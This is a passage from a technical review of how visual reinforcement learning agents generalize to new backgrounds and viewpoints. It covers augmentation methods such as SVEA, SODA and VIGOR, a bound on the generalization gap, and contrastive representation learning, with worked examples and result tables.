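Song and colleagues found in several tests that larger networks generalized better, even though a smaller network has less room to memorize scenery. Adding layers to the linear policy reduced the gap between training and test performance, although the extra layers did not let it represent anything new. They also showed three image networks only the irrelevant part of the input, so that an agent could succeed only by memorizing each level. The smallest network could memorize 30 levels but not 50, the middle one could memorize two but not five,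 and the largest could not memorize even two. It is unclear why size helps, since the standard mathematical measures of network complexity predicted the gap poorly.

### Backgrounds that never changed

Observational overfitting does not fully explain the results of agents trained on black backgrounds in KAGE-Bench. A background that is always black cannot predict progress, so these agents had no misleading signal to learn from.

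A more likely explanation is that the agents never learned to suppress their response to backgrounds that aren't black. A black pixel enters the network as 0. Suppose the network multiplies one background pixel by a weight of 0.8. In training the result is always 0.8 × 0 = 0, so the weight has no effect and the agent's errors don't change it. If the pixel has a value of 0.5 in the test, it contributes 0.4, and thousands of other pixels contribute in the same way. A real image network reuses its weights across the picture, so training does adjust many of them, but only for patterns that appear somewhere in the training images. The encoder's output for a purple or noisy background can then be a vector unlike any the policy was trained on, and the policy hasn't learned how to respond to it.

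Agents trained on red, green and blue backgrounds had to choose the same actions whatever the colour, so responding to it would have lowered their reward. The platforms are different because the agent needs to see them. They are always cyan in training, so the agent can find them by colour alone, and it may lose that cue when they turn red.

Grigsby and Qi observed the effect on the encoder directly by rendering one state of the ball-and-cup task with hundreds of floor patterns and recording the encoder's output vector for each. A perfect encoder would have returned the same vector every time. The vectors varied much more for agents trained with cropping alone than for agents trained with recoloured images. The latter also kept nearly all their return on new floors.

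### A bound on the loss

Lyu, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding What Affects the Generalization Gap in Visual Reinforcement Learning*, turned this idea into a mathematical bound. Let x be a clean image and x̃ the altered image of the same state, and let φ be the encoder. The key quantity, ρ, is the largest distance between the two encodings:

‖φ(x̃) − φ(x)‖ ≤ ρ for every state

The bound assumes that behaviour changes smoothly. If two encodings differ by some amount, the actions may differ by at most L_π times that amount. If two actions differ, the rewards may differ by at most L_r times as much. The altered image can therefore change the reward at each step by at most L_r · L_π · ρ. Adding up an episode of N steps, with discount factor γ, gives

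gap ≤ L_r · L_π · ρ · (1 − γᴺ) / (1 − γ)

For an episode of 1,000 steps with γ = 0.99, the fraction is about 100. If ρ = 0.1, L_π = 2 and L_r = 0.5, the reward changes by at most 0.1 per step and the discounted return by at most 10. The full bound also has terms for the limited number of training episodes and for changes in the physics or the starting state. The physics and starting-state terms are zero when only the visuals change. Lyu and colleagues conclude that the best way to reduce the gap is to bring the encodings of clean and altered images closer together.

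The derivation compares the rewards under clean and altered images along the same sequence of states, even though a different action normally leads to a different next state. If a new background makes the walker misplace a foot and fall, the proof includes the reward lost in that step but omits the loss from the fall, because it assumes the walker continues as if it had stepped correctly. Accounting for the change in states would add a term that can grow exponentially with episode length, and over 1,000 steps the bound could become too loose to be useful.

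Lyu and colleagues also make strong smoothness assumptions about the physics, the reward, the policy and the encoder, and they acknowledge that the physics may not always satisfy them. When a foot hits the ground or a character just misses a ledge, a tiny difference in action can cause a large difference in outcome.

One study compared six methods on tasks from Hansen and Wang's benchmark. It recorded episodes on clean images, then altered the colours or the background in the recordings and measured how much the encodings and actions changed. DrQ, which generalizes poorly, usually had the largest changes in both. The changes were usually small for the three methods that generalize best: SODA (Hansen and Wang's own method), SVEA, and PIE-G, which uses an encoder already trained on ordinary photographs.

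The task of standing upright was an exception, where DrQ's encodings moved less than those of SVEA and PIE-G under strong colour changes and the harder videos, yet its actions moved more. Lyu and colleagues explain that DrQ's policy is more sensitive to small differences in the encoding, and the bound accounts for this sensitivity through L_π. The distance between encodings is therefore not enough to rank methods. Multiplying every encoding by ten and dividing the next layer's weights by ten would make the distance ten times larger without changing the agent's behaviour. The change in action is a fairer way to compare methods, but it explains less, because the induced-policy theorem already guarantees that some actions changed.

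### Does the bound fit KAGE-Bench?

Cherepanov and colleagues did not measure encodings, so the bound has not been tested directly on their game. The split between backgrounds would be expected if agents trained on black encode a purple scene very differently from a black one, while agents trained on pictures encode two pictures alike. The bound takes ρ as given, so the explanation for a large ρ has to come from the training images.

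Lyu and colleagues also prove a simpler version of the bound, which multiplies the distance between the images themselves by the encoder's sensitivity. On KAGE-Bench, that distance alone is a poor predictor of the damage. Replacing one background picture with another changes much of the image but reduces success by less than 10%, while adding seven small copies of the agent's character changes much less of the image and reduces success by 92%. The damage depends on whether the encoder responds to the pixels that changed.

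The bound also cannot explain the ranking by success rate, because it applies to return. Success in this game depends on a threshold and on whether the agent jumps, neither of which is smooth. Filters reduce the agents' distance by 12% and their success rate by 87%, and a bound on return places no useful limit on the second drop.

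## Does altering the training images make agents robust?

Training on a single background does not teach an encoder to treat other backgrounds the same way. Data augmentation encourages this by altering the images at random before each update, for example by cropping or recolouring them, while keeping the recorded actions and rewards. It requires no extra experience from the agent and no labels showing which pixels belong to the background.

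The technique only works if the alteration leaves the value of each action unchanged. Hansen, Su and Wang write this condition as an equation in *Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning with ConvNets and Vision Transformers under Data Augmentation*, their 2021 paper on SVEA. If τ(s, ν) is the image s after an alteration with random settings ν, then

Q(s, a) = Q(τ(s, ν), a)

must hold for every image, action and setting. Recolouring the sky behind the walker meets the condition, but mirroring the image of the cart and pole breaks it. A pole that leans right needs a push to the right. In the mirrored image the pole leans left, yet the recorded action still pushes right, so the agent would learn the wrong response to a left-leaning pole. Cropping can also do harm, as it seems to have done on KAGE-Bench.

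### Small shifts mainly speed up learning

In *Reinforcement Learning with Augmented Data*, Laskin, Lee and colleagues (2020) tried ten alterations with standard algorithms and called the approach RAD. They cropped, shifted, mirrored and rotated images, hid parts of them, turned them grey and changed their colours. They altered every frame in a stack in the same way, so the motion between frames stayed intact.

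On the walking task, cropping or shifting the images raised the final return more than any other alteration. Cropping means rendering the scene at 100 by 100 pixels and cutting out a random 84-by-84 square. Averaged over six DeepMind Control tasks, RAD scored 898 after 500,000 steps, while plain SAC scored 218 on unaltered images. SAC scored 902 when it received the true positions and speeds instead of images. Altering the images therefore closed nearly the whole gap between learning from pixels and learning from the state.

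In these experiments, Laskin and colleagues tested the agents on the same visuals they were trained on, so the scores measure how fast and how well the agents learned, not how robust they were. DrQ, from the same year, shifts each image by up to four pixels and can average both value targets and value estimates over several shifted copies.

Neither RAD nor DrQ helps much when the colours change. On the walking task, RAD scores 883 under the training visuals and 400 on color_hard, the harder recolouring test in Hansen and Wang's benchmark. DrQ scores 892 and 520. Shifting an image leaves its colours and background the same, so the encoder is never trained on different ones. Researchers call such alterations weak augmentation. Strong augmentation changes the appearance of the scene far more, which can prepare an agent for new visuals but makes learning harder.

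### Recolouring, overlaying and masking

Random convolution passes the image through one convolutional layer with random weights. Each new pixel is a weighted mix of the colours around the old one, so the scene keeps its shapes but takes on new colours and textures.

Random overlay, which Hansen and Wang introduced in 2020, blends the training image o with an unrelated photograph ε:

t(o) = (1 − α) · o + α · ε

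They set α to 0.5 and drew the photographs from Places, a collection of 1.8 million varied scenes. A pixel with brightness 0.2 becomes 0.5 where the photograph's brightness is 0.8. The half-transparent photograph covers the walker as well as the background, so the agent has to make out the legs through it.

Spectrum random masking, which Huang, Peng and colleagues published in 2022, works on frequencies instead of pixels. A Fourier transform describes an image as a sum of wave patterns, from broad changes in brightness (low frequencies) to edges and fine texture (high frequencies). Park and colleagues describe the method as removing random bands of middle and high frequencies so that the agent cannot depend on any one kind of detail. In their 2026 comparison, spectrum random masking came second to their own method.

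Hansen, Su and Wang compared six alterations within SVEA. Random convolution, random overlay and a combination of colour changes with small geometric distortions gave the best results on color_hard. The same three caused the most problems when the researchers simply added them to DrQ.

### Why strong augmentation upsets Q-learning

The critic learns from targets that it helps to produce, since each target includes its own estimate for the next image. RAD and DrQ alter that image too. Suppose that the walker receives a reward of 0.9, as in the earlier example, and that the critic's estimate is 70 with one photograph laid over the next image and 86 with another. The targets are then

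0.9 + 0.99 × 70 = 70.2

0.9 + 0.99 × 86 ≈ 86.0

although the walker did exactly the same thing. With small shifts the estimates barely differ, but with strong alterations they can differ a great deal. The errors also feed on themselves, because the critic's estimates today determine its targets tomorrow. In an actor-critic method, the actor chooses the next action from the altered image too, and a poor choice adds a further error.

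Hansen, Su and Wang identify another problem, which they call over-regularization. Strongly altered images are hard to fit, so the critic's errors on them can dominate the updates and worsen its estimates for clean images too.

Adding random convolution to existing methods lowered their returns on the walking task under the training visuals, from 892 to 560 for DrQ and from 883 to 260 for RAD. On color_hard, DrQ's return rose slightly, from 520 to 569, while RAD's fell from 400 to 246 because RAD had learned too poorly to have much skill to transfer.

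### SVEA: clean targets, mixed images

SVEA changes which images each part of the agent learns from. One update has four steps:

1. Draw an experience from the replay buffer and compute the target q from the clean next image.
2. Make a strongly altered copy of the current image.
3. Estimate the value of the recorded action from the clean image and from the altered copy, and move both estimates towards q.
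4. Update the actor on clean images only, without letting this update change the encoder.

"Clean" images here still receive DrQ's small random shift. With s for the clean image, s′ for its altered copy and f for the encoder, the critic's loss is

L = α · (Q(f(s), a) − q)² + β · (Q(f(s′), a) − q)²

In most of the experiments α and β are both 0.5. Suppose that q is 80.1 and that the critic estimates 78.1 from the clean image and 70.1 from the altered one. The errors are 2 and 10, so the loss is

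0.5 × 2² + 0.5 × 10² = 52

The update raises both estimates, but it pushes five times as hard on the estimate for the altered image. If the target had come from an altered next image, it might have been 70.2. The critic's poor estimate of 70.1 would then have nearly matched the target, so the update would have left it nearly unchanged.

The actor is never trained on strongly altered images, so it can become robust to them only through the encoder it shares with the critic. If the encoder learns to give the clean and altered images similar vectors, the actor will choose similar actions. The loss encourages similar vectors but does not guarantee them, since the critic can estimate the same value for two different vectors that lead the actor to different actions.

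SVEA learned faster than DrQ in 27 of 30 cases, covering six alterations and five tasks, when both methods used the same alteration. DrQ could match SVEA's progress per step by averaging over more altered copies, but then needed about six times as much computing time.

The researchers also took SVEA apart on the walking task, using random convolution throughout. The table gives average returns over five training runs.

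| Next image used for the target | Current images in the critic's loss | Training visuals | color_hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Clean and altered (SVEA) | 833 | 760 |
| Altered | Clean and altered | 872 | 605 |
| Clean | Altered only | 596 | 569 |
| Altered | Altered only (DrQ with convolution) | 560 | 569 |

Including clean images in the loss raises the return under the training visuals by more than 200 points. Clean targets make little difference there, even though noisy targets are the paper's main explanation for unstable training. They help more on color_hard, where SVEA scores 155 points higher than the version with altered targets. That gap is about as large as the standard deviation between runs, so some of it may be due to chance. At least on this task, the evidence for over-regularization is stronger than the evidence for noisy targets.

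Strong augmentation mattered even more when Hansen, Su and Wang replaced the usual image network with a vision transformer, which splits the image into patches and learns how they relate. With a transformer on the walking task, DrQ's score fell from 920 under the training visuals to 94 on color_hard, while SVEA's fell from 918 to 877.

### SODA: matching the encodings

In SODA, Hansen and Wang's 2020 method, the actor and critic learn only from weakly augmented images. After every two reinforcement learning updates, a separate update trains the encoder to give a strongly augmented image nearly the same encoding as the original.

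For this purpose, a small network reduces each encoding to 100 numbers. Another network takes the numbers for the altered image and predicts those for the original. If ẑ is the prediction and z the true result, the loss is

L = ‖ ẑ/‖ẑ‖ − z/‖z‖ ‖²

Dividing each vector by its length makes the loss depend only on direction. The loss is 0 if the two vectors point the same way and 1 if they are 60 degrees apart. The vector for the original image comes from a slowly updated copy of the encoder, which keeps the target steady.

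An encoder that gave every image the same vector would make this loss zero but would be useless. Hansen and Wang argue that the reinforcement learning updates discourage this outcome, because the agent cannot earn reward if the encoding contains no information about the scene.

SODA reduces the distance between the encodings of clean and altered images, which is close to the ρ in Lyu and colleagues' bound. SVEA requires only that the values estimated from the clean and altered images match. Both did far better than cropping or shifting in the tests of 2020 and 2021. The table gives averages over the five tasks in Hansen and Wang's benchmark, where video_easy replaces only the sky and video_hard also replaces the floor.

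| Method | color_hard | video_easy | video_hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAD (crops) | 568 | 521 | 106 |
| DrQ (shifts) | 603 | 578 | 139 |
| SODA with random convolution | 850 | 583 | – |
| SODA with random overlay | 826 | 810 | 442 |
| SVEA with random convolution | 895 | 687 | – |
| SVEA with random overlay | 889 | 848 | 468 |

### Does the alteration have to resemble the test?

Sceptics can object that augmentation works only when the training alterations happen to resemble the test. Hansen, Su and Wang partly agree, since they expect better generalization when the range of training alterations overlaps with the range of test changes.

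The table supports the objection. Random convolution changes colours and textures but adds no new objects or scenery. It works very well on new colours, yet SODA with convolution does no better than DrQ when a video replaces the sky. SVEA with convolution does better than DrQ on average but worse on the two walker tasks (612 against 682 for walking, and 795 against 873 for standing). The overlaid photographs help with both kinds of change, probably because they add new shapes and colours together.

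The resemblance does not have to be close, however. Training on the photographs prepared agents well for the test videos, even though the photographs are still, half-transparent and spread over the whole image, while the videos move, are opaque and leave the agent's body uncovered.

SVEA also helped a simulated robot arm in tests that changed the camera position, colours, lighting and background together. Using SVEA with random convolution, the arm reached a target in 89% of test episodes, compared with 60% for DrQ, and pushed a cube to its target in 48%, compared with 26%. The tests do not show how well the arm would have done if only the camera had moved, a change that random convolution does not imitate.

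### Generated pictures and objects

Image generators can supply more realistic variety than random colours or blended photographs. Lee and Hwang's diffusion-guided adaptive augmentation (2025) uses the image generator Stable Diffusion to make altered training images. According to Park and colleagues, the process is guided by saliency maps, which mark the pixels that most affect a network's output and so can indicate which parts of the scene matter to the agent. Park and colleagues did not include the method in their comparison.

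In *World-Gymnast*, Sharma, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained a robot-arm policy that takes images and a written instruction. The policy practised inside a world model that generates video of what the arm's actions would do, and a vision-language model judged whether each attempt succeeded. For 10% of the training episodes, an image editor added irrelevant objects to the first frame. The researchers instructed the editor not to move anything already there and to keep the task achievable. The world model then continued the video from the edited frame.

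The policy succeeded in 58% of attempts before reinforcement learning, 74% after ordinary training in the world model and 78% after training that included the added objects. These figures come from the original, uncluttered tasks, so they do not measure resistance to clutter. The 4-point gain from adding objects is also small compared with the reported uncertainties of 3 and 2 points. Adding new instructions or five new tasks instead of objects raised success to 81%, so the benefit may come from variety in general.

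Sharma and colleagues report that the policy trained with added objects was the most robust in cluttered scenes held back from training, but they support this with example videos rather than success rates. They ran all of these tests inside the world model. The paper's real-robot results are for policies trained without the added objects.

The added objects also don't meet the formal definition of noise, because the arm can touch them. In one example, before reinforcement learning, the policy picked up a dinosaur along with the carrot it was supposed to move. Avoiding that mistake requires learning to choose the right object, which is a different skill from ignoring a video behind the robot.

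### Augmentation inside a world model

SVEA and SODA were designed for agents that choose each action directly from the current encoding. Park and colleagues' method, VIGOR (October 2026), applies strong augmentation to agents that plan with a world model. The main version builds on TD-MPC2, whose encoder turns the image into a vector and whose dynamics model predicts the next vector from the current one and an action. Before acting, the agent simulates many three-step action sequences, compares their predicted rewards and values, and takes the first action of the best sequence.

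Park and colleagues argue that a changed background harms such an agent at two levels. It distorts the encoding of the current image, and the dynamics model then builds each prediction on the one before, so the error can grow. If the first encoding is off by 0.1 and every prediction multiplies the error by 1.5, the error after three steps is

0.1 × 1.5³ ≈ 0.34

The agent then chooses between plans on the basis of futures that are all wrong.

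VIGOR has three components. The first splits each training batch in half, shifts every image by a small random amount, and overlays a photograph on each image in one half.

The second component, dynamics-level consistency, trains the dynamics model to make the same predictions whether or not the starting image had a photograph over it. Starting from the encoding ẑ of a shifted or overlaid image, the dynamics model d predicts the encoding that follows action a. The target z is the encoding of the real next image with only a small shift:

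L = ‖ d(ẑ, a) − z ‖²

The model then predicts the next step from its own prediction, and the comparison continues to the end of the planning horizon. As in SVEA, the target stays unaltered even when the input is heavily altered.

The third component, encoder-level stabilization, adapts SODA's loss. It pulls the encoding of an overlaid image towards the encoding of the same image with only a shift. Park and colleagues added it because training the dynamics model could otherwise distort the encoder, which the planner and the critic also use.

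The tests of the batch split used two DeepMind Control tasks and two from Robosuite, a set of simulated tabletop robot tasks. The scores are average zero-shot returns.

| Alteration of the training images | DeepMind Control | Robosuite |
|---|---|---|
| Shift only | 690 | 113 |
| Overlay only | 399 | 149 |
| Shift and overlay on every image | 516 | 189 |
| Shift on every image, overlay on half (VIGOR) | 823 | 238 |

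With overlays alone on the whole batch, the agent reached only 48% of VIGOR's score on DeepMind Control, well below its score with no overlays. On Robosuite, where the visual changes are more severe, shifts alone gave the worst result. Other proportions also did worse than an even split. With overlays on a fifth of the images, the agent scored 795 on DeepMind Control and 179 on Robosuite. With overlays on two thirds, it scored 732 and 209.

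Removing the dynamics loss lowered the scores to 734 and 111, and removing the encoder loss lowered them to 770 and 211. The dynamics loss therefore matters most on Robosuite, as expected from the two-level explanation. With neither loss, the scores were 627 and 79, exactly the paper's averages for plain TD-MPC2 on the same tasks. That version was therefore probably the unmodified agent. If so, the experiment does not show how much overlaying half the batch would achieve without the two losses.

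The evidence that errors grow with each prediction is also indirect. Two-dimensional plots show plain TD-MPC2's predictions drifting apart when the visuals change, while VIGOR's stay together. Park and colleagues also lengthened the planning horizon to five and ten steps on two tasks, and VIGOR still reached similar performance. But they report learning curves for that experiment, not scores under new visuals, so it does not measure how an error caused by a distractor grows.

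VIGOR's components also helped DreamerV3, whose actor chooses actions at test time without planning. They raised its average return under changed visuals from 635 to 768 on six DeepMind Control tasks and from 64 to 98 on four Robosuite tasks.

### Swapping one alteration for another

Park and colleagues replaced the photographs used in VIGOR's training with random convolution or spectrum random masking on three DeepMind Control tasks. The original and both new versions kept high average scores, whereas VIGOR should have lost much of its advantage without the photographs if robustness depended on a resemblance between training and test images. The researchers concluded that robustness comes from VIGOR's consistency losses, not from the choice of alteration.

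Their more detailed results do not fully support that conclusion. The version with random convolution did well on changed colours, but its performance dropped sharply when videos replaced the background. The average understates this drop because five of the seven kinds of test change involve colour or lighting and only one involves video. The 2021 results for SVEA showed the same pattern. VIGOR's losses make an agent less dependent on the choice of alteration, but they do not train it to handle kinds of change missing from its training images.

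VIGOR ranks first or close to first on every other kind of change, but it is still weak against background video, even when it trains with photographs. SimGRL, a 2024 method that also overlays pictures in training and shifts them, scores best on the hardest videos.

### Changes of viewpoint

VIGOR's main tests shift the camera slightly but never turn it. Park and colleagues ran a separate test in which the camera turned by up to 27 degrees in an easy setting and 72 degrees in a hard one, either before the episode or continuously during it. Every method they tried performed much worse, and none could control the agent reliably.

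None of the alterations in this section can imitate a camera turn. Recolouring, overlaying and masking leave every object in place, while cropping and shifting move the whole picture at once. When a real camera turns, near objects move differently from far ones, limbs look shorter or longer, and parts of the body come into view or disappear. In the cart-and-pole task, the agent sometimes left the picture entirely. A program cannot compute the view from the side using only the finished image.

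Two methods from 2023 and 2024 adapt the agent to a new viewpoint using spatial transformers, which are network components that learn to warp an image or its encoding. But the agent needs some experience of the new view first, so these methods are not zero-shot. Park and colleagues describe zero-shot robustness to changes in both appearance and viewpoint as largely unexplored.

With a simulator, researchers can change the scene before rendering it. Dupuis, Rabarisoa and colleagues argue in *Domain invariant Q-learning for model-free robust continuous control under visual distractions* (2022) that this is better than altering finished images, because the simulator can change the camera, colours and background without destroying information about the task. At every step, their method (DIQL) renders the same hidden state twice, once without distractors and once with all three from the suite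 of Stone and colleagues.

The critic then learns from all four combinations of current and next image. Let L_ij be its squared error when the current image comes from view i and the next image from view j. The loss is

J = L₁₁ + L₂₂ + L₁₂ + L₂₁ + β · Var(L₁₁, L₂₂, L₁₂, L₂₁)

The variance term penalizes a critic that is accurate for one combination and inaccurate for another. Unlike SVEA, DIQL computes half of its targets from distracted images, which introduces the noise that SVEA was designed to avoid.

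Dupuis and colleagues trained the agents for 500,000 steps with mild distractors, then tested them on new background videos at five distractor strengths, from none to about three times the training level. DIQL did much better overall than SAC trained on distracted images alone. Simply averaging the losses over the clean and distracted views did not improve on SAC, so showing the agent both views was not enough.

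These agents had seen a moving camera in training, so their results don't show how they would handle a viewpoint change that the training never included. The main tests also varied camera, colour and background together, so the overall scores do not show how much of the gain came from better handling of the camera. On a real robot, the method would need either a good simulator or a second camera to get two images of the same moment.

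## Does contrastive learning teach an agent to ignore the background?

Contrastive learning trains an encoder, without rewards or labels, to give similar vectors to two views of the same image and dissimilar vectors to views of different images. Comparing different images stops the encoder from giving every image the same vector, which SODA's loss does not prevent by itself. Whether the encoder also learns to ignore the background depends on what the two views have in common.

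### How CURL works

Srinivas, Laskin and Abbeel (2020), in *CURL*, added a contrastive loss to SAC. Each update uses a batch of 512 images, each a stack of three frames, and has five steps:

1. Cut two random crops from each image, as RAD does.
2. Pass the first crop through the agent's encoder to get a vector q, the query.
3. Pass the second crop through a slowly updated copy of the encoder to get a vector k, the key. After each update, every weight in the copy becomes 95% of its old value plus 5% of the main encoder's value.
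4. Score every query against all 512 keys with the product qᵀWk, where W is a learned matrix.
5. Adjust the encoder and W so that each query scores highest with the key from its own image.

The key from the same image is the positive, and the other 511 are negatives. The loss, InfoNCE, comes from *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding* (2018). With k₊ for the positive and the sum running over all 512 keys, it is

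L = −ln [ exp(qᵀWk₊) / Σᵢ exp(qᵀWkᵢ) ]

The fraction is the probability of picking the right key out of 512. If every key gets the same score, that probability is 1/512 and the loss is ln 512, or about 6.24. If the positive scores 10 and every negative scores 0, the loss is about 0.02. This loss and the critic's error train the encoder at the same time, with equal weight.

Srinivas and colleagues designed CURL to speed up learning rather than to make agents robust. It averaged a score of 846 after 500,000 steps on six DeepMind Control tasks without distractors. Much of its gain over plain SAC may come from image cropping, since RAD, which has no contrastive loss, averaged 898.

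### The background can solve the matching task

The InfoNCE loss does not depend on reward. If every image in the batch has a different background, an encoder that records only the background and discards the walker can match every pair of crops and drive the loss towards zero. This is possible because the two crops of an image are offset by at most 16 pixels in each direction, so both show most of its background.

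With fewer backgrounds, this shortcut reduces the loss only partly. If eight still backgrounds each appear in 64 images, an encoder that records only the background cannot distinguish the 64 keys that share it, and its loss is ln 64, or about 4.16. To reduce the loss further, the encoder has to record something else, such as the walker's posture. The shortcut works better with a playing video because each frame is a different picture.

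The argument proves that the encoder can satisfy the loss by using the background, but training may not settle on that solution. CURL's critic also trains the encoder to keep whatever predicts reward. *Robust Robotic Control from Pixels using Contrastive Recurrent State-Space Models* (Srivastava, Talbott and colleagues, 2021) tested CURL on the suite of Stone and colleagues, where its average return fell from 859 without distractors to 223 in the medium dynamic setting. That is well above the 89 that Stone and colleagues reported for SAC with cropping, so there is no sign that the contrastive loss made the agent more fragile.

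But CURL did not learn to ignore video in general. In a test with background videos only, Srivastava and colleagues raised the number of training videos from 2 to 60. CURL's average return on unseen videos fell from 593 to 525, mainly because its score on the ball-in-cup task dropped from 580 to 220.

### Predicting the future keeps whatever is predictable

Contrastive prediction uses a later image as the positive example. A network predicts that image's encoding from the current image, and usually the actions that follow, and is trained to pick out the real encoding from among negatives. In *Temporal Predictive Coding For Model-Based Planning In Latent Space*, Nguyen, Shu and colleagues (2021) argued that this favours task-relevant information, because the encoder only has to keep what it can predict over time.

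That works for camera grain but not for a looping video. Frame 18 always follows frame 17, so recording the frame number helps identify the future image. A still background is even easier to predict because it looks the same at the next step.

*Joint Embedding Predictive Architectures Focus on Slow Features* (2022) reports a simple test with a dot moving over a noisy background. Methods that predict future encodings kept track of the dot when the noise changed every frame, but lost it when the noise stayed fixed within an episode. Gulati and Nemenman (2026), in *Contrast encodes inductive bias*, reproduced the failure and traced it to the negative examples. These normally come from other episodes, each with its own noise pattern, so a model can pick the right answer from the pattern alone.

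Gulati and Nemenman then drew the negatives from other moments of the same episode. All the candidates had the same pattern, so recording it no longer helped. The dot's position became about as easy to read from the encodings as it was with an encoder trained directly on position. In videos of a real pendulum, encodings that had clustered by episode now formed a ring ordered by the pendulum's angle.

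The fix needs episodes that cover a wide range of states, and it works least well when the noise changes over roughly the length of an episode. It also protects less against a playing video, because the frames differ within an episode and can still identify the right moment. *H-JEPA* (2026) makes a similar point about a clock or a fan: its analysis does not separate their predictable movement from a fixed background.

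### CoRe: predicted against actual states

CoRe, a method by Srivastava and colleagues, uses a recurrent network, which carries an internal state from one step to the next. The network predicts the encoding of the next image from the previous state and action. The contrastive loss compares this prediction with the real encoding and uses every other image in the batch as a negative. Further losses train the model to predict the reward and to infer which action led from one state to the next (inverse dynamics).

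A batch holds 32 sequences of 32 steps, or 1,024 images, so some negatives always come from the same episode. If each sequence had its own still background, an encoder that recorded only the background could not get its loss below ln 32, or about 3.47, compared with 6.93 for random guessing. The reward and inverse-dynamics losses also encourage the encoder to record the robot, since the background affects neither.

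Srivastava and colleagues removed parts of the design in turn. The table gives returns in the medium dynamic setting after 500,000 steps, averaged over ten training runs.

| Agent | Recurrent | Contrastive loss | Models how states change | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CURL | No | Yes | No | 223 |
| Recurrent CURL | Yes | Yes | No | 232 |
| Recurrent SAC | Yes | No | No | 198 |
| Recurrent SAC with dynamics | Yes | No | Yes | 244 |
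| CoRe with image reconstruction | Yes | No | Yes | 147 |
| CoRe | Yes | Yes | Yes | 480 |

The result depends on several components of CoRe. A version without recurrence also did much worse, although it trained on the same kind of batches. The researchers argue that recurrence helps because the recurrent state changes only slightly at each step, so predictions for neighbouring moments start out alike and the model has to learn the small differences between them. Removing both the reward and inverse-dynamics losses also hurt performance. Restoring either one recovered much of the lost performance on every task except reacher, where the reward loss mattered far more.

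The suite's videos are largely predictable because they run back and forth without a cut, so CoRe's success cannot be explained simply by unpredictable backgrounds. Increasing the number of training videos from 2 to 60 also raised CoRe's average on unseen videos from 665 to 855, while more variety did not help CURL.

Taking negatives only from the same episode improved CoRe on most tasks but harmed it on reacher. The target in reacher stays in place for the whole episode, like a still background, so the loss discourages the encoder from recording it. *Predictive Objectives Discard Exogenous Control-Relevant Features* (2026) examines the wider risk of losing features that the agent needs but cannot influence. A compromise is to mix negatives from the same episode with negatives from other episodes, and *Contrastive Representations for Temporal Reasoning* (2025) describes a training method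 with a setting that controls the proportion.

### World models without pictures

Dreamer, the predecessor of DreamerV3, learns its world model partly by reconstructing each image, so a busy background can take up most of the model's capacity. Two methods replace reconstruction with contrastive losses.

*Dream to Generalize* (Ha, Kim and Kim, 2025) describes Dr. G, a method from 2023. Its first contrastive loss matches a slightly shifted image with the same image overlaid with a half-transparent photograph. The photograph appears in only one of the two views, so encoding it does not help match them. The original background is visible in both, but it cannot identify the pair because the agent trains in clean scenes, where the background looks much the same in every image. This protection against encoding the background would weaken if distractors were present during training.

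The second loss matches the world model's predicted state to the encoding of the real image. Both the prediction and the encoding come from images with photographs over them, so this loss does not itself discourage the model from encoding the photograph. An inverse-dynamics loss then trains the model to recover the agent's actions from successive predicted states.

In zero-shot tests on six tasks, Dr. G averages 560 when a video replaces the sky and 509 when it replaces both the sky and the floor. CURL averages 282 and 59. This comparison does not isolate the effect of the contrastive losses because CURL, unlike Dr. G, never trained with photographs. SODA did train with them and averages 244 when the video replaces both, but it has no world model. When Ha and colleagues removed the loss between imagined and real states, performance collapsed, as expected, because that loss was the world model's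 main source of training. Removing inverse dynamics also reduced the zero-shot scores considerably. Each result comes from three training runs.

*Contrastive World Models* (Li, 2026) trains the other method with distractors present. The method contrasts the current state and upcoming actions with small patches of future images. Li compared it with Dreamer and with a version that predicts future encodings without negatives, on three tasks with three runs each. All three did about equally well on clean images. With coloured balls bouncing in the background, the version without negatives failed on every task. With natural videos, Dreamer failed too, and Li's method was far ahead.

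Li suggests that distractors do not consistently help to predict the patches. This is doubtful for bouncing balls, whose paths are easy to predict. The version without negatives also lacked the patches, so the experiment does not show whether the negatives or the patches made the difference.

### Predicting rewards instead of images

A target that contains no picture offers nothing to gain from recording the background. Yang and Wang (2022) took this route with CRESP, in *Learning Task-relevant Representations for Generalization via Characteristic Functions of Reward Sequence Distributions*. CRESP is not contrastive. From one image o and a fixed list of actions a, it predicts the rewards r that will follow. If s is the task state behind the image, then

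p(r | o, a) = p(r | s, a)

so two images of the same posture have the same target whatever lies behind the walker. Fixing the actions matters, because a policy that reacts to the background would let it influence the rewards.

CRESP predicts the whole distribution of rewards rather than only their average. It draws random weights, multiplies the rewards by them and adds up the results. The network predicts the cosine and sine of that sum. For rewards of 0.9 and 0.7 and weights of 1 and 2, the sum is 2.3 (ignoring discounting), and the targets are about −0.67 and 0.75. The average cosine and sine for every possible choice of weights together determine the distribution.

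Wang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization in Visual Reinforcement Learning with the Reward Sequence Distribution*, trained CRESP in one, two or three environments with different moving backgrounds, then tested it on unseen background videos. The table gives averages over six tasks, with standard errors of roughly 50 to 85 points.

| Method | One | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRESP | 439 | 649 | 674 |
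| DrQ | 499 | 566 | 635 |
| CURL | 467 | 533 | 542 |

CRESP had no advantage when trained in a single environment. A reward target removes the training pressure to encode the background, but it provides no information about how other backgrounds look. The gains were larger for changing colours, where CRESP scored 526 after training in two environments, compared with 350 for DrQ.

Wang and colleagues also compared prediction targets on two tasks. Predicting rewards directly gave better returns than contrasting the present image with a future one, at every horizon they tried. They then measured how well a small network could identify the background, out of 20, from the encodings. Encodings learned by direct reward prediction held about as much background information as those learned by contrastive prediction, and CRESP's held less. CRESP's way of predicting the distribution therefore seems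 to matter, not just its use of rewards.

Their theoretical guarantee is weak at the horizons they used. If an encoding can predict the next T rewards, the best policy based on it loses at most

2γᵀr̄ / (1 − γ)

of the discounted return, where r̄ is an upper limit on the reward. With γ = 0.99, r̄ = 1 and T = 5, the limit on the loss is about 190, although the discounted return itself cannot exceed 100. CRESP performed best with a horizon of five steps, so the case for it rests on the experiments.

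### What the two views should share

In *What Makes for Good Views for Contrastive Learning?*, Tian, Sun and colleagues (2020) give the general rule that the two views should share everything the task requires and nothing else. Two crops of a distracting scene share too much, because both contain the background. Negatives from a single episode can leave the encoder with too little task-relevant information, as they did on reacher. The rule comes from information theory, but it cannot be applied just by reading the loss, because InfoNCE is not a valid measure of shared information, as Ryu, Yeddanapudi and colleagues (2025) showed in *Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation*.

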